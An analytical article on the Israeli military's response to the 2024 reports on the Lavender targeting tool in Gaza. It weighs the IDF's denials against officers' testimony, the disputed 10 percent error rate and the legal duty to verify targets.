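# The Israeli military's response to the Lavender reports

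## The April 2024 reports and the IDF's first answer

Lavender is a software tool that intelligence soldiers of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used in the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. According to press reports, it is an AI system that rates people as likely militants, and officers approved bombings based on its ratings with hardly any checking. The IDF disputes this, saying that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that a human analyst must verify every target.

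The dispute began on April 3, 2024, when +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024). It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI tools for generating targets. +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), which ran its own report, so both reports rest on the same testimony.

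According to the officers, Lavender analyzes surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Anyone rated above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, though the number changed with the threshold, which officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets.

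The officers said that in earlier wars the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long inquiry into each one. After October 7 it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank. About two weeks into the war, a sample check found that Lavender had an error rate of about 10 percent, and from then on nobody had to look at the raw intelligence behind a rating. One officer, "B.", spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, to make sure the target was a man. Tracking software then alerted officers when the man came home, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night with his family inside.

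The dispute involves two rules of the law of war. Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects, and is at issue when a strike kills a man wrongly marked as a fighter. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. It is at issue when a strike on a correctly marked man kills his family.

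### The statement to the Guardian

The IDF answered at once, and the Washington Times (2024) quoted the denial from the IDF's website on April 3. The IDF statement, posted as its response to the Guardian, opens with Hamas's practice of placing fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals, mosques and schools. The six officers partly agreed, telling Abraham about tunnels under hospitals and militants who travel in ambulances. But they also said that the army chose to strike marked people in houses where there was no military activity.

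The IDF then wrote that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", or one that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said its information systems are merely tools for analysts. The second part of the denial covers much more than the first. Identifying someone as an operative can mean making the final decision that they are one, which the IDF reserves for the analyst. But a number from 1 to 100 for how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction, however it is used. If the officers are right about the ratings, the second part of the denial is wrong.

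According to the statement, the tool "is not a system, but simply a database" used to cross-reference sources and produce up-to-date "layers of information" on the military operatives of terrorist organizations. In *Expedient or Reckless*, an essay for the international law blog Opinio Juris, Christopher Elliott suggested that such a layer might be a map overlay, like the cafés shown on a phone map, or a chart of people and their connections. Either way, he reasoned, software fills the layer with people, following parameters that somebody has set. Calling the tool a database leaves open whether it works this way, since a database can hold a column of scores. The Guardian itself had reported on an "AI database", according to UPI's (2024) summary of its story.

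Noah Sylvia, a research fellow at the British defense think tank RUSI, interpreted the IDF's answer as describing something like the programs that sort and clean raw intelligence and find correlations in it. He argued in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that even such a tool would count as decision support, and that analysts would need to know how it links a person to an armed group and how reliable the link is. The IDF did not provide this information in April.

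Next, the IDF said that the database "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". This seems slightly inconsistent with the sentence before it, which describes the people in the database simply as "the military operatives of terrorist organizations". A few days later, UPI objected that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of purported Hamas members is in effect a list of potential targets. The IDF had itself stated the legal premise of this objection, writing that a person identified as a member of an organized armed group is a lawful target and that its policy on this had not changed during the war.

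The IDF's defense relies on the word "confirmed". In its view, an entry in the database is only a lead, and a person becomes a target once an analyst has verified him. The defense therefore depends almost entirely on verification. Verification also matters legally, because the laws of war presume a person to be a civilian, as Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out in its review of Israel's digital tools.

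The IDF wrote that "according to IDF directives, analysts must conduct independent examinations" and check each target against the legal definitions and the IDF's own further restrictions. It did not say how long an examination takes or what evidence the analyst must see. Elliott noticed that it also did not explicitly deny the reported 20-second check. The officers told Abraham that for junior militants the only check was whether the voice was a man's. The army assumed that a woman's voice meant the machine had made a mistake, since the armed wings have no women. A civilian man with a high rating would therefore pass the check.

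The IDF also said that its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and that "such assessments are not made categorically". But two of the officers had said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior militant, without weighing the particular case. The IDF called unguided bombs standard equipment in developed militaries and said that the "clear majority" of the munitions in its strikes were precision-guided. Three officers had said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants marked by Lavender.

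Those last two claims are compatible. Abraham cited an American intelligence estimate, which CNN had reported in December 2023, that about 45 percent of the air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided bombs. By that estimate most of the munitions were guided, though whether the majority was a clear one is debatable, and the overall figure can't be used to tell which bombs went to which kind of target.

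Finally, the IDF rejected the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". That claim goes further than what Abraham had reported. He wrote that the army marked 37,000 people and their homes for possible strikes, that it systematically attacked marked people at home, and that thousands of Palestinians died as a result. The IDF could reject such a policy and still have routinely bombed suspected militants in their houses, and its statement did not deny doing so. Human Rights Watch later confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that alerts operators when a marked person has entered a particular place, like "Where's Daddy?", the tracking program the officers described.

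### What the IDF told +972, and Shoshani's remarks

The IDF Spokesperson also replied to +972 and Local Call, in slightly different words. In that reply, the IDF denied using AI to incriminate targets but described its software as "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination", as Abraham quoted it. Incrimination is the army's term for building the case that a particular person is a militant whom it may attack. The IDF thus described the tools as part of that process, whereas someone who read only the Guardian statement might think Lavender was a filing system with little direct role in it.

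Like the IDF, the officers called Lavender an auxiliary tool, but they said this changed when the army approved automatic use of its lists about two weeks into the war. The IDF's description may therefore be a fair account of how analysts used Lavender before the approval, and the disagreement is over what happened afterward.

On April 7 the IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani posted a shorter version of the response on social media. He wrote that the Guardian was describing "a mere database that cross-checks existing information on operatives in terrorist organizations", of a kind other militaries also use. He said it was not a list of operatives eligible for attack, omitting the earlier qualifier "confirmed". He added that deciding whether to strike is a separate process from designating a target, and that every intelligence target needs the approval of both an intelligence officer and a field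 commander. The remarks UPI quoted do not include the IDF's earlier claim that it has no AI system that predicts who is a terrorist.

Two approvals protect a wrongly marked person only if at least one of the two people re-examines the evidence that he is a militant. A commander can conscientiously weigh the likely civilian deaths against the value of the target and still take the identification on trust. B. said that once he had checked the voice, there was permission to bomb, subject to an examination of collateral damage. That examination is a second step in his account, but it would not have caught a mistaken identification.

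### Directive and practice

The IDF's statement and the officers' accounts conflict much less than they seem to. The IDF described what its directives require, while the officers described what people did in the target rooms in the autumn of 2023. An officer can spend 20 seconds on a target even when a directive requires an independent examination of every one.

Elliott used this to reconcile the two accounts. He argued that the Israeli side correctly describes the tools' purpose and the intended targeting process, while the newspapers' sources describe how soldiers used the tools under pressure. He hypothesized that, in the shock after October 7, software meant to help analysts became a way of validating targets.

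The hypothesis is attractive, but it does not resolve every conflict between the IDF's statements and the officers' testimony. The officers told Abraham that the army gave "sweeping approval" for the lists and that officers had to treat a marking more or less as an order. They were not describing colleagues who took unauthorized shortcuts. If their account is right, a wartime instruction had displaced the standing directive, and citing the directive in April 2024 did not answer the reports. Some of the IDF's wording, such as "does not use" and "are not made categorically", also describes what the army does rather than what its rules require. Those claims are either true or false, and they can be compared with the officers' testimony.

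*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that what is known of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Some of the best-known details rest on few sources. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, and the 20 seconds come from B. The officers also disagree about dates. Several said the army approved automatic use about two weeks into the war, but "E." said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another officer said home tracking was extended to everyone on Lavender's list some weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza.

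Some of the officers who described the cursory checks also defended them, which supports their credibility. People who approve of a practice have little reason to invent it to embarrass the army. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another officer thought investigating a junior militant in wartime wasted manpower, and he was willing to accept the errors. The short checks did save labor, since at 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in a little over 200 hours.

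Elliott cited the air force's own announcement that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. He thought careful legal review was impossible at that pace. A former American military lawyer named Cox replied in the comments under the essay that not every target file needs a lawyer, and that Elliott had misunderstood the targeting process and treated anonymous sources as established fact. Elliott answered that many of the targets struck in the first week probably did not meet any test of urgency.

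The figures have a simpler weakness as evidence about Lavender, which is that they cover the first 100 hours, well before the army approved automatic use of the lists, according to the officers. They show an air force in a great hurry, which makes hasty checking later easier to believe, but they don't show how anyone checked a Lavender rating. That would require the IDF's own logs. RUSI's Sylvia made much the same point when he wrote that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

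### The lecture by "Col. Yoav"

The IDF's claim that it has no AI system that tries to predict who is a terrorist appears to conflict with what one of its own officers said before the war. In February 2023, the head of the data science and AI center of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, spoke at Tel Aviv University's AI Week under the name "Col. Yoav". According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he called one system among the most significant tools his people had built "and are operating today". Given a list of previously incriminated people, it finds other dangerous people within seconds, a job that used to take hundreds of investigators weeks.

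The Jerusalem Post recorded Yoav's summary of the method. The unit starts from small groups of people, identifies their close personal connections, calculates relevant features, ranks the results and sets thresholds. Feedback from intelligence officers then improves the algorithm. Yoav said the new methods helped produce 200 new targets in ten days during the fighting of May 2021.

Abraham later obtained footage of the lecture and the slides. The slides show the machine taking in data on existing Hamas operatives, learning their features and rating other Palestinians by how closely they resemble those operatives. Yoav was emphatic that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions".

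Human Rights Watch identified the technique as positive-unlabeled learning. The algorithm is given labeled examples of only one kind, in this case people the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group. Everyone else is unlabeled and could be a militant or a civilian. The algorithm learns what the labeled people have in common and then searches the rest of the population for people who share those traits. Yoav had described the tool as "for finding new terrorists", and Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

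The commander of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel, also wanted a machine that rates people. In 2021 he published a book called *The Human-Machine Team* under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." The Guardian identified him in 2024 through a private Google account that the book had exposed, according to Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024). Sariel complained that people are a "bottleneck" in wartime because they cannot find and approve enough targets in a day. He proposed a "target machine" that would score people on hundreds or thousands of features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. A human would still decide whether to attack. The book never mentions Lavender, and a proposal from 2021 is weak evidence of what officers did in 2023.

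Yoav may have been talking about some other tool in the lecture, a possibility Human Rights Watch leaves open. In that case, the IDF's description of Lavender as a database could be true, but its denial would still contradict the lecture because it covers every AI system the IDF uses.

It seems unlikely that the army had given up the system by April 2024, which would make "does not use" literally correct in the present tense. Yoav was praising the tool as a working success eight months before the war, and the army would have wanted it most in a war against tens of thousands of little-known militants. Some of the officers told Abraham that the mass marking of junior militants for strikes on their homes had stopped by the time he published, but the army could have stopped that practice without scrapping the software. In any case, the Guardian had asked about the earlier months.

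Ynetnews's report of the same lecture gives the IDF a better case. It said the system picked out the leaders of Hamas rocket units "from a large pool of known militants". Sorting known militants by role does not require predicting whether anyone is a militant, which would fit both the IDF's "layers of information on the military operatives" and Shoshani's "existing information on operatives". This may well be what the system did in 2021, but it is hard to accept as an account of the whole tool. The slides show it rating other Palestinians against known operatives, and there would be no point in "finding new terrorists" among people already on the list.

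The remaining possibility is that the IDF uses "identify" for something only a human can do. A machine that ranks people and passes the top of the list to an analyst would then have identified nobody. This is probably what the drafters had in mind. Yoav and Sariel both insisted that a human makes the decision, and in its reply to +972 the IDF accepts that the tools play a part in incrimination. In the current text of a longer paper from June 2024, the IDF (2024) says that the tools "do not autonomously select targets for attack", and nothing in the lecture contradicts this. The April wording went further. Ranking people by their similarity to known militants is an attempt to predict which of them are militants, and Yoav had told an audience in Tel Aviv that his unit was doing this.

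## What the 10 percent figure measured and how it is disputed

The claim that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten comes from the Israeli military's own check, as described by Abraham's sources. They said that before the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists, intelligence personnel "manually" checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had marked and found it right 90 percent of the time. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) adds that Unit 8200, which developed Lavender, did the checking after refining the algorithm and adjusting its search parameters.

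Neither report gives the exact size of the sample or the evidence the checkers used. The checkers presumably compared each marking with other intelligence on the same person, since they could hardly have questioned several hundred suspects in Gaza. In that case, the 90 percent measures how often Lavender agreed with the army's other files, and the check would have missed any mistake common to both.

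### What counted as an error

Abraham's article describes the other 10 percent in three ways. The introduction mentions "errors" in about 10 percent of cases and adds that Lavender sometimes marks people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none. The passage on the sample describes Lavender as 90 percent accurate "in identifying an individual's affiliation with Hamas". A later passage describes the 10 percent as people who "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all".

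These descriptions would classify a police officer employed by the Hamas government differently. A check for affiliation with Hamas would count him as a correct result, but he does not belong to the military wing. Under the rule of distinction, working for the Hamas government does not make him a lawful target. If the checkers tested only for affiliation, the share of marked people outside the military wing could have been well above 10 percent.

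The testimony gives some reason to suspect this. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team trained Lavender on data that included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defense workers, under the label "Hamas operative". B. said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the machine started bringing up police officers and civil defense personnel. Checkers who used the same loose definition would have counted them as correct identifications.

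A rough comparison supports the same conclusion. According to the Guardian, American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 people. Ninety percent of 37,000 is 33,300, which is more than even the highest estimate. Fighters from Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender also rated, could make up the difference, and the estimates may have been too low. Still, the list at its peak would have had to include nearly every fighter in Gaza, and B. said the army had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war. It is more plausible that 33,300 people had some affiliation with Hamas. However, the sample may have come from an earlier, shorter list.

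### From a percentage to a number of people

Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 wrongly marked people. A post for the Lieber Institute at West Point similarly infers that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. The army did not necessarily strike all 3,700, because the 37,000 were potential targets. One officer said that when an attack fell through there were always "another 36,000 waiting". Wrong markings could also cause more than 3,700 deaths, because a bomb on a wrongly marked man's house also kills the people inside with him.

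"Error rate" can also mean the chance that a system flags any given innocent person. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the standard formula that connects the two meanings. If π is the share of real targets in the population, s the chance of flagging a real target and q the chance of flagging an innocent person, then the share of flagged people who are real targets is sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)).

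If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of some 2.27 million civilians, the chance of marking a civilian (q) would be about 0.16 percent, or one in 600. Even that low rate would make a tenth of the list wrong, because civilians far outnumbered militants, who were little more than 1 percent of Gaza's population.

The 10 percent is also uncertain because it comes from a sample. Assuming a sample of 300 people, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. This range accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for mistakes by the checkers.

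The number of wrongly marked people who remained exposed to a strike depends on the verification that followed. If it caught half of the mistakes, 1,850 would remain. A check only for sex would catch a case where a militant had given his phone to his wife, but it would catch almost no wrongly marked men. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when the target had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". Other officers mentioned residents who had the same name and nickname as an operative, and relatives of militants whose communication patterns resembled theirs.

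The error rate also depends on the rating threshold. Suppose that 27,000 people score above a strict threshold and 5 percent of them are wrongly marked, and that lowering the threshold adds 10,000 people, of whom 30 percent are wrongly marked. The error rate for the whole list is then about 12 percent, close to the army's 10 percent figure. But if officers have already gone through the first group and start striking the second, 30 percent of their targets are mistakes. A single sample taken two weeks into the war is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on days when officers lowered the threshold because they had run short of targets.

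### The arguments in Lavender's defense

Neither the IDF's April 2024 statement nor its current procedures page, last updated in October 2026, mentions the 10 percent figure or gives another one. Few named Israelis seem to have disputed the 10 percent figure directly either. On the day the reports came out, the IDF spokesman Peter Lerner challenged other numbers, but not the error rate, in posts quoted by the Washington Times. He denied that the army had automatically approved any strike on a Hamas member with 15 to 20 expected casualties, or targeted one with 100 expected civilian casualties.

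Lavender could have an error rate even if it is only a database, as the IDF maintains. The IDF's position implies that the 10 percent figure can't be right because a database makes no predictions, but a database of militants can still list someone who isn't one. The army could measure how often this happens by checking a sample of a few hundred entries. The IDF's procedures page describes Lavender's data as "verified", and verification would be unnecessary if the data could not be wrong.

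Later reporting also supports the officers' account of the ratings. In December 2024 the Washington Post published an investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the army's systems. Three of them said that Lavender, developed in 2020, scored each person on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

The IDF also claims on the procedures page that its tools "reduce the risk of errors" in intelligence analysis, and it told the Post that "if anything" they had made a human-led process more accurate. This could well be true when an analyst has time to use them properly, because someone who sees every source on a suspect is less likely to miss the one that clears him. RUSI's Sylvia accepted that more data could reduce unintended casualties, provided the system did not produce frequent false positives.

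The IDF would have to compare analysts' error rates with and without the tools to show an improvement, and the procedures page contains no such comparison. Even if the tools lowered the error rate, they could still lead to many more mistakes. Before the war, the army's list of human targets held only a few dozen senior operatives. If analysts had misidentified a fifth of 50 people, they would have made ten errors, compared with 3,700 on Lavender's list. Sylvia, writing for IEMed (2025), concluded that the IDF was using AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than to refine it.

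Sylvia also saw no sign that the army corrected its models while they were in use. He cited +972's report that the army had stopped doing damage assessments after strikes on junior militants. Without those assessments, the army would have had little chance of finding out whether the 10 percent figure was accurate.

The most interesting defense is that people make mistakes too. B. trusted the statistics more than the judgment of a grieving soldier. The American commentator James Joyner, in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, called a 90 percent success rate "wildly higher than I would have guessed". He strongly suspected that American forces in Iraq, Afghanistan and Yemen were wrong considerably more often, because their intelligence was spotty. He offered no data, but he was right to ask what Lavender should be compared with, because a critic who objects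 to a 10 percent error rate needs some idea of how often people make the same mistake.

The sample check can't settle that comparison in Lavender's favor, because it treated the checkers' judgment as the correct answer. Every error in the 10 percent is a marking that a person reviewed and overruled. The army evidently trusted its analysts more than the machine in those cases, and the analysts could find the mistakes when they looked. B. compared Lavender with an angry soldier, but the army could also have checked every marked person as it checked the sample. The officers who defended the short checks thought this would take too much time, which is a different argument from saying that people would do it badly.

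Two sources told the Post about an audit elsewhere in the unit in which a language-processing tool predicted less accurately than a human officer would have. Another said that the army's software could not tell whether Hamas operatives who said "batikh", Arabic for watermelon, meant the fruit or a bomb. These were not tests of Lavender, but the same intercepted conversations may have fed into its ratings.

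### How closely analysts checked

The strongest objection to the way critics use the figure is that an error by Lavender does not necessarily lead to a mistaken strike. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), Tal Mimran, an Israeli law professor and former IDF legal adviser, and Gal Dahan, a researcher at an Israeli policy center, wrote that the reported 10 percent error rate and 20-second check were "alarming" if accurate. But they placed Lavender at a "very preliminary" stage, before a target room where legal advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers review each suggestion and sometimes reject it.

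The error rate for strikes could be lower or higher than the error rate for Lavender's markings. Lavender might correctly mark a militant who then gives his phone to his brother. Abraham also reported that bombs sometimes hit a house when the target wasn't there, because officers had not checked his location in real time. Neither problem would count as an error in a sample of Lavender's markings.

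Mimran and Dahan were describing the formal process, and they acknowledged that commanders under pressure tend to trust a machine's output too much. By the time he spoke to the Post, Mimran himself was worried about accuracy. He called AI a game-changer for pace, but when he was asked whether it was also one for quality, he said, "I don't think so."

The Post's sources described a wider range of practice than Abraham's. According to the NZ Herald's text, vetting a target from Lavender or Habsora (the Gospel), a separate tool that suggests buildings and other objects, took from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. In the Gaza division, some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another source said that at certain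 times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

This partly supports the IDF. There was a corroboration rule, and an analyst who spent five hours on a file was doing more than rubber-stamping it. The source who described the male-only check called the first cut "okay, because it's war", but said the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work". The word "sometimes" is consistent with careful checking in one target room and none in another, and Sylvia noted that IDF procedures are believed to differ between commanders and sectors.

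The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target factory early in the war. If all of them had done nothing but vet Lavender's 37,000 names, three minutes per name would have taken each soldier about six hours. Five hours per name would have taken each of them more than 600 hours, or eleven weeks of eight-hour shifts without a day off. The army could not have vetted the entire list that thoroughly in the first weeks, but it could have done so for a smaller number of people, and it only needed to vet those it was about to strike.

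Some of the checks also confirmed only a person's identity. One soldier told the Post that the army obtained real-time photos of people in their homes and used facial recognition to match them with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that these people were still active members. A correct match shows that the man in the house is the man in the database, but he may have been wrongly marked as a member.

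Former officials said that the intelligence reports senior commanders received did not indicate whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," one of them said. A commander who didn't know that a name came from Lavender would have had no particular reason to ask about the system's error rate.

The IDF told the Post that claims its use of AI endangered lives were "off the mark". An intelligence official said an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the military's "big data processing" systems.

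The New York Times published its own investigation in the same month. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reported the Times's finding that the army had struck targets with less intelligence than in earlier conflicts. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped select and vet targets, according to Country News. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7, but said its methods had consistently followed the law.

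## The IDF's longer account and the legal case for the process

The IDF had explained how those methods should work in a paper of June 18, 2024, on its use of data technologies in intelligence. The paper covers both Lavender and Habsora and is much longer than the April statement. The IDF updated the page on October 19, 2026, without marking the changes. The original already included the main steps of the procedure, since Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war at West Point, summarized them ten days after publication in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). The description of Lavender also predates the update, because Tal Mimran quoted it in the winter issue of the legal journal JUSTICE (2026). The questions and answers at the end of the page may be newer.

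The IDF begins by rejecting as "completely false" the claims that the tools use AI to select targets autonomously and that the army uses them to strike in violation of international law. The officers in Abraham's report had described people who approved targets too quickly to catch mistakes, which is not quite the first claim. Human Rights Watch, one of the IDF's sharper critics, agrees that the tools are not autonomous weapons and that a human decides whether to attack. The IDF is right about autonomy, but this does little to answer the officers' account.

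### From the analyst to the commander

The rules come mainly from an Intelligence Directorate standard operating procedure that binds every intelligence officer in the IDF. It defines whom and what the army may attack and requires a trained and authorized human analyst to identify each target. An authorized intelligence officer must then approve the identification.

After that, the target goes to people outside intelligence. Officers from several professions give their input, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The procedures require feasible precautions and a separate assessment of each strike's expected military advantage and civilian harm. They do not permit strikes "on a category basis".

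The officers who identify a target therefore do not decide whether to strike it. Mimran and Dahan wrote that the target room verifies "the factual assertions made" as well as the legality of the attack, so a second group would check again whether a man is a militant. The IDF is vaguer and wrote only that the professionals receive the intelligence "for their analysis and input".

Mimran estimated that the IDF's Southern Command, which runs the war in Gaza, had at most about 50 lawyers on rotation. Elliott estimated that perhaps ten of them were reviewing targets at any one time in the first week. If those ten shared 36 targets an hour, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target. That is enough time to read a prepared file and ask a question or two, but hardly enough to re-examine the intelligence. The army had probably validated some of those targets before the war, which would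 have left more time for the rest.

The procedure is secret. The IDF says it updates the procedure as needed, and the current page describes the regulations "in force" but does not identify the version that applied in October 2023, when the reported shortcuts began. Even a sound procedure would not be a complete legal defense if soldiers ignored it. Schmitt, who is broadly sympathetic to the IDF's account, reminded Israel that a state is responsible for its armed forces even when they exceed their authority.

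The army's lawyers had already endorsed a similar process for Habsora. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) asked the military about that system in December 2023, according to ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System*. In February 2024 the military replied that a human independently examines the intelligence behind every recommendation and that at least one other party must approve the decision. The Military Advocate General's Corps, the army's legal branch, added that using the system was "fully consistent" with Israeli and international law. Unsatisfied, ACRI joined the Akevot Institute in April in asking the attorney general for an independent outside investigation. The letters concerned a tool for finding buildings, so they don't show that the army's lawyers examined Lavender.

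### What the paper adds about Lavender

In the paper, the IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organizes existing intelligence and connects data points about "operatives in terror organizations". It writes that a person's inclusion in the database "cannot be solely relied upon" to identify him as someone the army may target.

The word "solely" allows an entry in Lavender to count as part of the evidence. The rule's protection therefore depends on what else the analyst needs, and the IDF names no minimum. The Washington Post reported that at times the only other requirement was a check that the target was male. A man's voice is technically a second basis for the identification, but it is almost worthless as evidence because half the population is male.

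The IDF also says that the tools may not be the sole basis for a target "regardless of how accurate they are". This statement conflicts with the officers' account of the sweeping approval that followed the sample check. If the rule was already in force and the officers are right, the approval violated it.

Schmitt gives an example of how an analyst might use the database properly. The army intercepts a call from a suspected Hamas operative's phone about a future rocket attack. To help determine whether the man is a lawful target, an analyst queries Lavender, which returns everything the army has collected on him. In this example the army suspects the man before consulting Lavender, whereas the officers said that Lavender supplied the name and the analyst then approved it. The same software could be used both ways, so the IDF's description of the first use does not rule out the second.

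Schmitt also wrote that Lavender has no "predictive" function, meaning that it does not anticipate who might join an armed group. The IDF's April denial was broader. A rating of how likely someone is to be a militant today would fit Schmitt's description but contradict the IDF's denial.

### Who counts as a member

The legal defense starts from the rule that an army may attack any member of an organized armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and any civilian directly taking part in the fighting. Under this rule, a junior fighter is as lawful a target as a battalion commander. Human Rights Watch accepts that the laws of war do not prohibit attacking a valid military target at home.

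*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) distinguishes the legal decision that members of a group are lawful targets from the factual decision that a particular man is a member. The defense tends to merge the two. The IDF's argument is strong on the legal decision, but the reports about Lavender concern the factual one.

A uniform is a very reliable sign that someone belongs to an armed force, and in a conventional war it usually settles the question. Members of armed groups in Gaza often don't wear one, so the army has to combine weaker signs, like the WhatsApp groups and changes of phone in Sariel's book. Wolf argues that several weak signs can together be strong evidence, but they only ever give a probability. Schmitt states the legal standard as reasonable grounds to believe that someone is a lawful target, which doesn't correspond to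 a particular score.

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock raised a more basic problem with the score, which she said expresses the probability of "membership in or closeness to" militant groups. A fighter's brother may be close to a group without belonging to it. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak likewise described the score as a measure of statistical resemblance to confirmed militants. Resemblance may be a reason to investigate someone, but the legal question is whether he is a member.

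Woodcock and Rehak conclude that the use of such software leads to systematic violations of the law. Human Rights Watch was more cautious, writing in September 2024 that Israeli forces would be violating the laws of war if they acted on the tools' assessments without sufficient scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result. That claim is easier to defend, because an analyst who uses a score only to decide where to look violates no law. Woodcock's description, in which everyone above the threshold "becomes a target", leaves out the analyst. This matches what the officers said about the period of automatic approval, but it assumes that analysts played no part in the decision, which the IDF disputes.

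The definition of a member is also uncertain. The IDF's procedure refers to organized armed groups, while its passage on Lavender refers to "terror organizations", which can be a much wider category. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organizations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. It had no evidence that the army trained Lavender on such a broad definition, but warned that the results would be biased if the army had done so.

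Even a well-known figure's membership in an armed group can be hard to establish. *Why Yahya Sinwar Was Not Hors de Combat*, the Lieber Institute's legal analysis of the killing of Hamas's leader, calls the question "both complicated and fact-intensive" in Sinwar's case because of his relationship to the different parts of Hamas. The law may be simpler for a junior suspect, but the army is likely to know far less about him.

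### The duty to verify

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian. Israel has not joined the protocol, but Wolf thinks the rule is probably customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

Schmitt argues that this duty supports using the software. An analyst with too much information may overlook the report that clears a suspect, and a tool that gathers everything in one place makes this less likely. He thinks it at least arguable that failing to use such tools could sometimes violate the duty, but acknowledges that their benefit depends on how accurate and reliable their output is.

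In reply to such defenses, Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage, including choosing the method, choosing the features and setting the threshold. An army choosing between slow human classification and a faster AI tool has to consider which wrongly marks more civilians. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why the AI tool must do worse, and the first precaution he suggests is to measure its false positive rate. According to the officers, the army took this precaution with its sample check. It then treated the result as a reason to check less, although a good result at one stage does not remove the duty at the next.

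Wolf argues that a precaution is "feasible" when its humanitarian benefit outweighs the military disadvantage, rather than whenever it is possible, so an army may take account of lost time and missed targets. In one of his examples, 99 percent of the people who show every sign of membership are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every sign, so a commander who insists on a full match misses the other half. On this reasoning, lowering the threshold is not automatically unlawful, even though it puts more civilians on the list.

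A 20-second check is harder to justify on these grounds. If the roughly 300 soldiers in the target factory had divided the list among themselves and spent 20 minutes on each name, each soldier would have needed only about 41 hours. It seems implausible that the army lacked the means for 20-minute checks for more than a short time.

Schmitt defends the 20 seconds as one step in a longer process. He also observes that soldiers can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, while verifying a suspected participant who isn't currently fighting takes "far greater effort". Most of the men Lavender marked were in the second group, at home and often asleep. If B. was right that soldiers only examined collateral damage after the voice check, the later steps did not make up for how short that check was.

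### Software and the people who trust it

No treaty bans AI in military operations, and Mimran and Dahan see no customary ban either. They argue that tools like Habsora do not directly violate any prohibition, since they only support human decisions. States are still discussing possible rules, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) contains recommendations for United Nations exchanges held in Geneva in June 2026. Existing law already applies to how an army uses the software.

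Mimran and Dahan's defense is conditional. They want states to review the legality of such tools, including Lavender, before using them. Article 36 of the same protocol requires its members to do this for new weapons and means of warfare. In JUSTICE, Mimran noted that the United States, "unlike Israel", conducts reviews although it is not a party. He largely defends the system, and he knows it from advising Southern Command as a reserve legal officer.

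They also want a separate approval and further examination in the target room for every target, "without exceptions". They argue that the law of war sets its standard of behavior for a human decision maker, and they warn of automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's output. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept relying on automated results even when other information contradicted those results.

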